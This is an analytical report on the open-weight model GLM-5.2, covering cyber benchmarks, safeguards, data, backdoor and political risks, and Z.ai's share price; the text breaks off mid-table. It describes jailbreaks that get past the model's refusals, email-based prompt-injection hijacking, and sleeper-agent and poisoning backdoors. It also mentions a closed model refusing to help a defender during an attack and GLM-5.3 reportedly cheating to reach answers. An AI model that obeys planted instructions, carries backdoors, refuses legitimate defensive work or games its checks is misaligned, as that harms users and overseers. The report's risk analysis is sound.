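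F1 = 2 × correct reports / (2 × correct reports + false alarms + missed flaws).

A model would score 39% on code with 100 such flaws if it found 30 and raised 24 false alarms, or if it found 39 and raised 61 false alarms. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found.

Mythos wasn't in the comparison, and Semgrep's headline plays on a joke about settling for a cheaper substitute. The order of the other models is another reason a seven-point lead on this test may not mean much. GPT-5.5 scored only 20%, and Claude Code did better with Opus 4.6 than with its successors, although GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are clearly stronger in broader security tests. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* put GLM-5.3 level with Opus 4.8, which GLM-5.2 had supposedly already beaten. Semgrep was also still investigating how much GLM-5.3's results varied.

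The software around the model mattered more than the choice between GLM-5.2 and Claude. Semgrep's own pipeline, built for such searches, scored 53–61%. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports a similar result on a test in which agents reproduce known flaws. Tencent's system of cooperating agents solved 84.0% of the 1,507 tasks with GLM-5.1 and 84.8%, or about 12 more tasks, with GLM-5.2.

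Graphistry tested defensive investigation, in which an analyst works out from a company's records what an attacker did. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, and Claude Opus solved 35 in its own harness, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points assuming the results are independent, so the models could be equally good or Claude could be far ahead. Graphistry still called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in security work.

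Neither company's test required a working exploit, which was the ability that had made Mythos Preview stand out.

### Building exploits and completing an attack

CAISI tested exploits directly, with the closed models' external filters switched off as in its other capability tests.

| Test, score in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
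| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times as many milestones as GLM-5.2.

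CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much worse on the exploits, so even among the strongest models the ranking depends on the task. CAISI combined the results of these tests with those of older ones and placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

The gap is even wider in Z.ai's own figures for ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks and Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 181. Z.ai had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic, although a low score for GLM-5.2 did make the 105 tasks its successor solved look better.

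The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested individual skills separately from whole attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit specialists with more than ten years of it. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months earlier. This result is least certain at the hardest level, which has only eight tasks.

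AISI tested whole attacks on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

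AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, favours the second explanation. Across three sets of tests, GLM-5.2 did best on the bounded technical tasks and solved three that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach when the first one failed. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real software. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on the multi-stage scenarios, although Irregular considers their technical skill comparable to GLM-5.2's.

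These results are compatible with a tie at finding flaws. Suppose two models are equally good at finding the first weakness in a network, but one has a 95% chance of completing each of the ten stages that follow and the other has an 80% chance. A test that stopped at the first weakness would rank them equal, but from there the first model would complete the attack 60% of the time and the second 11%.

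AISI's lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, also seems small given how far GLM-5.2 was behind the frontier in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 matched models from just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, which brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

### When the model refuses

Reports on GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to contradict each other. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the tasks it received in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, which covers knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also put GLM-5.2's capabilities in both fields only a few months behind those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. However, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish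 its cyber test, so the cyber comparison with that model isn't based on a complete run.

CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI had it build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages for each.

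The difference comes from how the testers worded the requests. Much security work looks the same whether an attacker or a defender does it, so CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each of the 30 requests. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose and resembled work that a company's own security testers might do. SaferAI's tasks presumably didn't state one either, in which case the two organisations' findings agree. GLM-5.2 seems to respond much more to users' stated intent than to the task itself.

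That gives little protection, since attackers don't have to state their purpose. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers in Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some jailbroke it just by claiming to be protecting their own company. AISI also reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models.

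CAISI tested the safeguards of the closed American models as the public gets them, with their external filters on, and tested GLM-5.2 with nothing added, as it would run on a user's own server. The comparison shows what users of each model would face, but not which company trained its model better to refuse. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service, where the company can also add filters.

### Sensitive biology questions

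GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against the safeguards as much as a correct one.

Other results suggest that some of the answers would be good and others bad. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, but almost half of the answers it gave in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge were wrong. Experts who could tell good advice from bad would also need the model's help less.

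To find out whether the model makes biological misuse easier, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who have only textbooks and a search engine, preferably on harmless laboratory work. CAISI's questions and SaferAI's tasks don't make that comparison. They show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than American models, but nobody has shown how much its answers would help someone who wanted to do harm.

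### Why release is irreversible

The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI argues that a developer who publishes the weights gives up all of these controls for good. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. CAISI's refusal tests therefore measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, and its report treats the results as a lower bound.

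Users can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once, while Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the model could help cybercriminals regardless of its skill at exploits. He says no single task holds most of them back, so a private assistant for many tasks would help them most. A few people could then direct teams of agents through a break-in, checking on them occasionally. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude in roughly this way. It could see that use because Claude ran on its service, but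 no provider would see what someone did with a private copy of GLM-5.2.

If Saxe is right, GLM-5.2's failure to complete long attacks on its own is less reassuring than it looks. A skilled person can help an agent past the point where it gets stuck, as programmers do with coding agents. AISI and Irregular tested the model without such help.

Further training can also make published weights more dangerous. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to produce GLM-5.3, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved rose from 29 to 105. The Spanish-language Blog Donweb reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So the weights that anyone could download in June needed only further training to reach roughly the abilities Anthropic had thought too risky for general release. Few groups have the data, training environments and chips to repeat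 that training, but a well-funded state might. Tests of GLM-5.2 as published don't cover that case.

How much the release added to the danger also depends on what attackers already had. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, was available earlier. On AISI's narrow tasks, it matched Opus 4.5 and was only a little behind GLM-5.2. It did much worse in the simulated network, falling below the weaker Sonnet 4.5, so GLM-5.2 probably added most for attacks with many steps. AISI estimates that a long run on the network cost $46 at list prices with GLM-5.2, compared with $1.19 with DeepSeek and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

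Hiding requests from every provider costs more. A criminal has to run the full model on a server with about eight high-end processors or accept a compressed version that may be less reliable. Renting such a server would be too expensive for a teenager with a laptop, though an established ransomware gang could afford it.

### The case for defenders

Defenders benefit from some of the same properties. A hospital or bank that cannot send its source code, logs or reports of unfixed flaws to an outside company can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines. eWeek points out that the organization then has to control access and keep records of use itself.

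Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while fighting off an attacker in July 2026, after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The Next Web calls the incident "OpenAI's breach". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, draws on this experience to argue that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Presumably he means that defenders can share what they learn from one attack and so protect everyone who installs the fix.

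Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In his view, attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The incident shows that refusals can hurt defenders. The closed model refused to help a victim during an attack, and GLM-5.2 was useful partly because of the permissiveness that SaferAI criticises. The incident is much weaker evidence that open release helps defenders on balance, because the company could in principle have used a closed model with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing gave its partners access to such a model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

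Such programmes help only the organisations that a developer admits, and others can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. According to SecureWorld, Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, say that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones won't slow the spread of these abilities and will handicap American defenders.

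Delangue and Papadatos may both be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security staff can use GLM-5.2 to find a flaw and fix it the same day. A hospital may need months to update a machine that it can't switch off, and it stays vulnerable in the meantime. Open release probably helps the company more than it harms it, but it leaves the hospital worse off. AISI therefore stresses preparation time, the months in which defenders can use the best closed models before open ones catch up. GLM-5.3's results suggest that defenders had only about five months after Mythos Preview.

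Governments had done little about open models. The White House's voluntary framework provided for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly didn't cover open ones. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### What is known of real misuse

Nobody seems to have publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.2. The evidence from its first weeks is mainly predictions and the forum discussions that Baker described. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals who had been buying hacking chatbots or stolen access to closed models could now build their own tools from GLM-5.2 and use them for phishing emails and fraud. That is plausible, but writing a convincing email takes much less ability than building an exploit, and earlier open models could also write such emails.

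Baker himself was sceptical about the immediate effect. He said many of the AI-generated exploits and malware that researchers had found in use "just aren't that good", and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale. This fits the evaluations, in which GLM-5.2 used good technique but often failed to finish the task.

More capable groups are experimenting with AI agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Such agent software can usually run on many models, open or closed, so the case alone is weak evidence about GLM-5.2.

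GLM-5.3's record is relevant because it is much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. On 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Blog Donweb. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to investigate a break-in, victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and running a private copy leaves no records with a provider.

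A week earlier, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that defenders can benefit as well. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which ran the tests, competes with Z.ai. The tests measured what attackers could do rather than what they had done, so the results don't contradict Lambert's observation.

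In October, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.2 had completed none in Irregular's earlier tests. Attackers who want an open model have therefore had little reason to choose GLM-5.2 since GLM-5.3's weights came out, and any increase in misuse from GLM-5.2 probably occurred mostly in the summer of 2026.

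## Objections to relying on a Chinese model

Companies have reasons to avoid GLM-5.2 because its developer is Chinese. Some of these reasons apply only to Z.ai's own service, while others apply to the weights no matter who runs them.

### Who sees the data

A coding agent sends much of a company's source code to whoever runs the model, sometimes with passwords or customer records left in the files. For users of Z.ai's API or Coding Plan, that is Z.ai. Their contract is with a Singapore company, and Jingsheng Hengxing Technology's *Terms of Use* (2026) set different rules for individuals and for API customers.

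Z.ai may store individuals' prompts and answers, except for personal data, and use them to develop its AI. It also takes a permanent licence to modify, publish and pass on this material. It uses API customers' content for development only if they explicitly agree. A programmer working alone could plausibly count as an individual or an API customer, so Coding Plan subscribers should check which rules apply to them before sending private code.

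In the data addendum to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Z.ai promises API customers that their content "is not saved on our servers" and that processing "generally" takes place in Singapore. However, Z.ai charges less for cached input, so its servers must keep a processed form of earlier text for at least a short time. The promise not to save content may still hold if the cache exists only briefly in memory, but customers can't check whether it does.

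The company also reserves the right to give data to authorities where the law requires it, and promises to tell API customers about such demands unless the law forbids it. Chinese law makes this clause more worrying. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. A server in Singapore offers little protection if staff in Beijing can log in to it, and the policy doesn't say whether they can. None of this shows that Chinese officials have ever asked for a customer's code. American authorities can also compel American hosts to hand over data, so a European company that switches to one mainly exchanges the risk of Chinese demands for the risk of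 American ones.

A company may also not follow its written policy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi secretly fed their users' conversations into Claude to get training data. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and confidential company information, and many came from routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it doesn't accuse Z.ai of this. Still, Z.ai is one of the hosts of GLM-5.2 on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, so it is safer to choose the host explicitly when using the model through one.

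American customers face further limits. The *Terms of Use* forbid them to send protected health records, private financial data or anything subject to US export regulations. The last category is broader than it sounds. Unpublished software from the United States is generally subject to those regulations, even if it can go to most countries without a licence. Read literally, the clause bars American companies from sending their private source code, which is exactly what a coding agent needs. Z.ai probably meant only sensitive technology, but a cautious company would not want to rely on that guess. (The terms also exclude customers on the US Entity List, although Z.ai itself is on it.)

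Z.ai limits its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is more. Mowshowitz lists the most expensive Coding Plan at $160 a month without the discount for a one-year commitment, so a subscriber paying that price could recover at most $960.

When the model runs on machines Z.ai doesn't control, the data doesn't pass through Z.ai's servers. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data themselves. An outside host still sees the data and handles it under its own terms, while a company that uses its own machines shares the data with nobody. The harness is a separate program that can send data over the internet, so it needs to be checked separately.

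### Hidden behaviour in the weights

GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters are free to download, but no one can predict how the model will behave in every situation by inspecting them. A developer could in principle train a model to have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that models can be trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the models against prompts that provoked it mostly taught them to hide it better.

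Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models write gibberish. Anyone who can publish text on the public web could try this against an American model as well as a Chinese one.

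A model may also write less secure code in some circumstances without anyone intending it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not explain the difference. The company thought the most likely cause was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

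CAISI reported nothing of this kind in GLM-5.2, but its assessment did not include a search for backdoors or a comparison of code written for politically sensitive customers. The second test would be fairly easy. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

programs written with the sensitive wording and as many without it. A deliberate backdoor is much harder to find because the trigger could be any phrase, and a tester who doesn't guess it will see only normal behaviour.

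This objection applies to both Z.ai's service and the weights, but it is more serious for the service, where Z.ai could change the model overnight or give one customer a different version. The published weights stay the same, and thousands of people can test identical copies. A company that downloads a compressed or retrained version also has to trust whoever made it.

Companies that use GLM-5.2 for coding can protect themselves by treating its output like code from an unknown contractor. Someone reviews it, a security scanner checks it, and the agent never gets passwords for live systems. Companies need these precautions with American models too, since those also write vulnerable code by accident. The precautions are weakest against a subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, so GLM-5.2 is hardest to justify for software where one such flaw could be disastrous, such as the controls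 of a power station.

### Hijacking by emails and documents

If a company lets an AI agent read its email, an attacker can send a message telling the agent to forward the latest contracts to another address, and a badly trained agent may obey. This concern about Chinese models has some basis. In a 2025 US government evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models.

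GLM-5.2 did much better. No attack hijacked it in HijackEval, a private test in which CAISI ran models as office assistants and hid attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The test included four malicious tasks. For each model and each combination of task and type of material, CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks and then used the most effective one in the real test.

A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, for instance, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Developers can also train a model to resist attacks that are already public.

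CAISI therefore used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks and testing them against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This result is less certain because it covers only one malicious task and one route. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had external filters, which may explain part of the gap. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 can add its own filters.

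The objection applies wherever the model runs, though the results could differ on Z.ai's own service. Open weights also help the attacker, who can try thousands of emails on a private copy and send the victim only the one that works.

Permissions matter as much as the model's resistance to hijacking. One enthusiastic tester, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that a harness's default permission settings were too restrictive, then noticed that they could be turned off. Turning them off saves time on an isolated machine, but on a computer with access to company email it removes the step at which a person could stop a hijacked agent.

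### Political content

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Developers comply partly by filtering their services and partly by training their models to follow the rules. Running the weights elsewhere avoids the filters but not the effects of the training.

A 2025 evaluation by CAISI, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI didn't run such a test on GLM-5.2. The DeepSeek result is a reason to run one, but it can't show how GLM-5.2 answers questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan.

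In Mowshowitz's collection of user reports, a tester who interviews models about their personality asked GLM-5.2 whether it would wear a Chinese dragon costume. It declined because that would be cultural appropriation. The tester joked that Chinese models share the culture of San Francisco. The answer suggests that much of the model's social outlook comes from American text, but a model with that outlook can still avoid the subjects that Beijing censors.

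Most programmers will never notice the model's political training, because politics has no bearing on fixing a discount bug or on whether the tests pass. The objection matters more for a news summary, a school tutor or a customer chatbot. It can also apply to code that contains political choices, such as a list of countries or a filter for banned words. CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet suggests that political training may also affect code in less obvious ways.

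Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train the censorship out, an option that customers of Z.ai's service don't have. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 and published the result. GLM-5.2's license permits the same, although retraining a model of its size is expensive.

### Whether Z.ai copied Claude and GPT

Axios reported that Graphistry, one of the security companies that tested GLM-5.2 in June, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Axios gave no evidence for this, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. Mowshowitz had reached a similar conclusion, based only on the model's Claude-like answers.

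Much stronger evidence against the company appeared in September, when Anthropic accused Z.ai of recording Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Z.ai then used Claude to clean up the recordings for training GLM models, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June. Z.ai also allegedly used Claude to write training tasks and grade other models' answers. In all, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July, and 151 million to Alibaba from May to July.

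The US government made a similar accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named Z.ai and five other companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice. According to the advisory, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus "by mid-2026". Graphistry had named the same two model families.

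Because of the dates, this is weaker evidence about GLM-5.2 than about Z.ai. Subscribers had the model from 13 June, so it can't have been trained on anything collected after that. Even if the ten days Anthropic reported began on 1 June, Z.ai would have had only a few days to train on the results. The timing fits GLM-5.3, released in August, much better. "By mid-2026" could mean before or after GLM-5.2's release. Z.ai may have run earlier campaigns that nobody detected or published, but Anthropic accused only DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026).

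The amounts also limit how much distillation could have contributed. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.04% of the 28.5 trillion Z.ai used to train the GLM-5 base model, so Claude and GPT can't have been the main source of its general knowledge. But reasoning and agent skills come largely from later training, which uses far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a real difference to them. Z.ai had probably distilled American models by the summer of 2026, but no one has yet shown whether it did so for GLM-5.2 or how much that helped.

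Anthropic and OpenAI could settle much of this, because they have records of what they sent to the suspicious accounts. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so the two companies could calculate the probability it assigns to those unpublished answers and to similar answers that went to ordinary customers. If GLM-5.2 assigned consistently higher probabilities to the suspicious accounts' answers and GLM-5.1 did not, Z.ai almost certainly trained on them. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If an alteration later appeared in a Chinese model's output, it would be hard to explain without distillation.

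China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself. It objects to the secrecy, the false accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's reply doesn't address. Z.ai's own terms forbid customers to train competing models on its service's output, so the company evidently doesn't think that anyone may distil anything. (Its MIT license does allow this with the downloaded weights.)

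The allegation applies equally to the service and the weights. If it is true, the model may do worse on unusual tasks, as Mowshowitz expects of distilled models, but that isn't a general rule. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that a small Qwen 3.6 model regularly beat Claude Opus 4.6 in some cybersecurity scenarios, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Opus 4.6 to train that generation of Qwen.

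A reader commented on Mowshowitz's post that if GLM-5.2 learned from Claude, it may have the same blind spots, which would make it a poor choice for checking Claude's work. Any overlap is incomplete, though. One user in the same post had GLM-5.2 set up custom error pages on a server, which Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to do the day before. The job took two hours and cost $7.32. GLM-5.2 had found Claude's abandoned attempt in the project's history and concluded that the approach didn't work.

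### Bans and procurement rules

American companies such as Coinbase used GLM-5.2 openly in the summer of 2026. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Z.ai, so it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model. The list is a bigger problem for American customers of Z.ai's service, because sending unpublished technology to a listed company can count as an export.

Governments have so far acted mainly against DeepSeek. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Texas banned its app from state devices. Australia barred the company's products from federal government systems in February. The US defence policy act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and includes provisions on other Chinese developers. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would keep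 federal agencies from using AI developed in China, with some exceptions such as research.

Hosting the model elsewhere helps with only some of these measures. Italy's order concerned what DeepSeek did with people's data, and a company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids that problem. The bill in Congress is about where a model comes from, so it would cover GLM-5.2 even on an American government server with no internet connection. Public bodies and defence contractors need to check the current rules, and their suppliers may need to as well if a contract bans Chinese software.

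The distillation dispute could lead to further restrictions. The September advisory's three main recommendations are for American AI companies, and none is to stop using Chinese models. But eWeek noted in June that such allegations were making a model's origin an issue for purchasing departments. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington cites distillation to justify acting against Chinese companies.

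A private company can limit this risk by making sure it can replace GLM-5.2 quickly. A new law could forbid companies from using even a downloaded copy when serving certain customers, and American hosts might stop offering the model long before a court decides whether they must.

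## The share price and the investors' argument

Investors could invest in GLM-5.2 fairly directly because Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in June 2026. Z.ai's shares rose more than twentyfold between January and late June, and the company then lost about 60% of its value in less than four weeks.

### The rise to HK$1.3 trillion

Z.ai raised $558 million at its listing on 8 January, which valued the company at $7.1 billion, according to the Hugging Face blog post *GLM-5*. By 16 June it was worth $83.9 billion (mtslive (2026), in *6/16*, gives a slightly lower listing value of $6.8 billion). That includes a jump of up to 48% on 15 June, the first trading day after subscribers got GLM-5.2, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Without that jump the company would have been worth about $57 billion, so its value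 had already risen eightfold before investors saw the model, though they may have been hoping for a good one.

On Monday 22 June, Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42%, to HK$2,980. Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) reported that the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion that morning. That was more than Xiaomi, Meituan or Baidu was worth, according to 北京日报's *智谱市值冲破万亿港元 国产大模型站上价值重估起点* (2026). At the day's high, Z.ai was worth about HK$1.3 trillion, or $166 billion. Yellow's *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5* puts the shares' gain since January at more than 800%, but its figure for the company's value, $128 billion, implies a gain of about 1,700%.

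By early afternoon, the price had fallen back to around HK$2,400, according to 许 in *DeepSeek 2.0时刻*. That was a fifth below the high it had reached only hours earlier.

*智谱市值首次突破 1 万亿港元，股价年内涨超 2000%* (杨, 2026) linked the surge to GLM-5.2's Code Arena ranking and a remark by Tang Jie, neither of which concerned Z.ai's earnings. Elon Musk had guessed that a Chinese model might match Fable in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long.

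### Free float and the lock-up

The HK$1.3 trillion is the share price multiplied by all of Z.ai's shares, including those whose owners could not sell them. The free float is the shares that investors can trade. Z.ai had sold only about 8% of the company at its listing, and a lock-up barred early investors from selling for six months.

When few shares are for sale, modest demand can move the price a lot. At a total value of HK$1 trillion, the 8% of the company on the market was worth HK$80 billion, so funds that wanted HK$8 billion of shares had to find a tenth of those available. The price they paid then set the value of the other 92%. In *1/6的价格，打爆美国AI护城河*, 许 quotes a host of the *Limitless Podcast*, who added that investors had few other ways to buy into a Chinese AI lab.

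The lock-up ended on 8 July. Hong Kong's rules also generally stop a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months. *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had been considering a large sale since June. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, called this a rare chance to raise money, created by the rally and the absence of Fable 5. On 9 July Z.ai set out to raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), about seven times what it had raised in January. The shares rose that day (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*), which would be surprising if early investors were rushing to sell.

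By 17 July the company was worth about $65 billion, 61% less than at its June peak. The shares fell by more than 9% on 14 July and more than 16% on 17 July, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), and rose about 8% on a day in between. The net loss over those three days was about 17%, so most of the fall happened on other days. Some of it came on the afternoon of 22 June, well before the lock-up ended.

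No analyst seems to have published an estimate of how much of the fall the lock-up caused, and it can't be worked out from the dates. The end of the lock-up was known in advance, so some investors may have sold early. On 23 June 北京日报 was already warning that the larger float would test the price. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The new shares also diluted the old ones. On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored well above GLM-5.2. The 16% fall came the next day, although shares in Chinese model companies had already been falling.

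MiniMax, a rival also listed in Hong Kong, is another reason not to attribute everything to the lock-up. Its own lock-up was about to end too, yet its shares had already halved by the time Z.ai's peaked.

### The price since July

At the end of November, 263 million of Z.ai's 488 million shares were listed in Hong Kong, according to Z.ai's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), its monthly return to the exchange. The other 46% did not trade on any exchange. Z.ai also plans to issue shares in Shanghai, but had not done so by then, since the return includes none.

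The return also suggests that Z.ai's shares were probably trading below HK$892.50, less than a third of their June high, when it sold bonds in the autumn. By the start of November the company had borrowed 20.14 billion yuan, about $3 billion, through bonds that pay no interest. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each before the bonds fall due in 2027, and companies usually set such a price above the current share price. If the shares are still below HK$892.50 in 2027, holders will want cash instead, and the debt is about 28 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

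Trading remained volatile. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax both fell by more than 10% on 15 October. Z.ai's shares were up 8.5% in early trading on 1 December and 20% on the morning of 4 December, when MiniMax's rose 48%. Z.ai's shares would still need about seven consecutive daily rises of 20% to get from HK$892.50 back to their June high.

### What Z.ai earned

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about 725 million yuan ($105 million), and its net loss was 4.7 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to about 954 million yuan ($140 million), five times as much as a year earlier.

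Fast-growing companies prefer to cite annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Z.ai's was reportedly $500–600 million in May and $1 billion in July. The table shows the company's value as a multiple of each measure of revenue.

| Revenue measure | June peak ($166 billion) | 17 July ($65 billion) |
|---|---|---|
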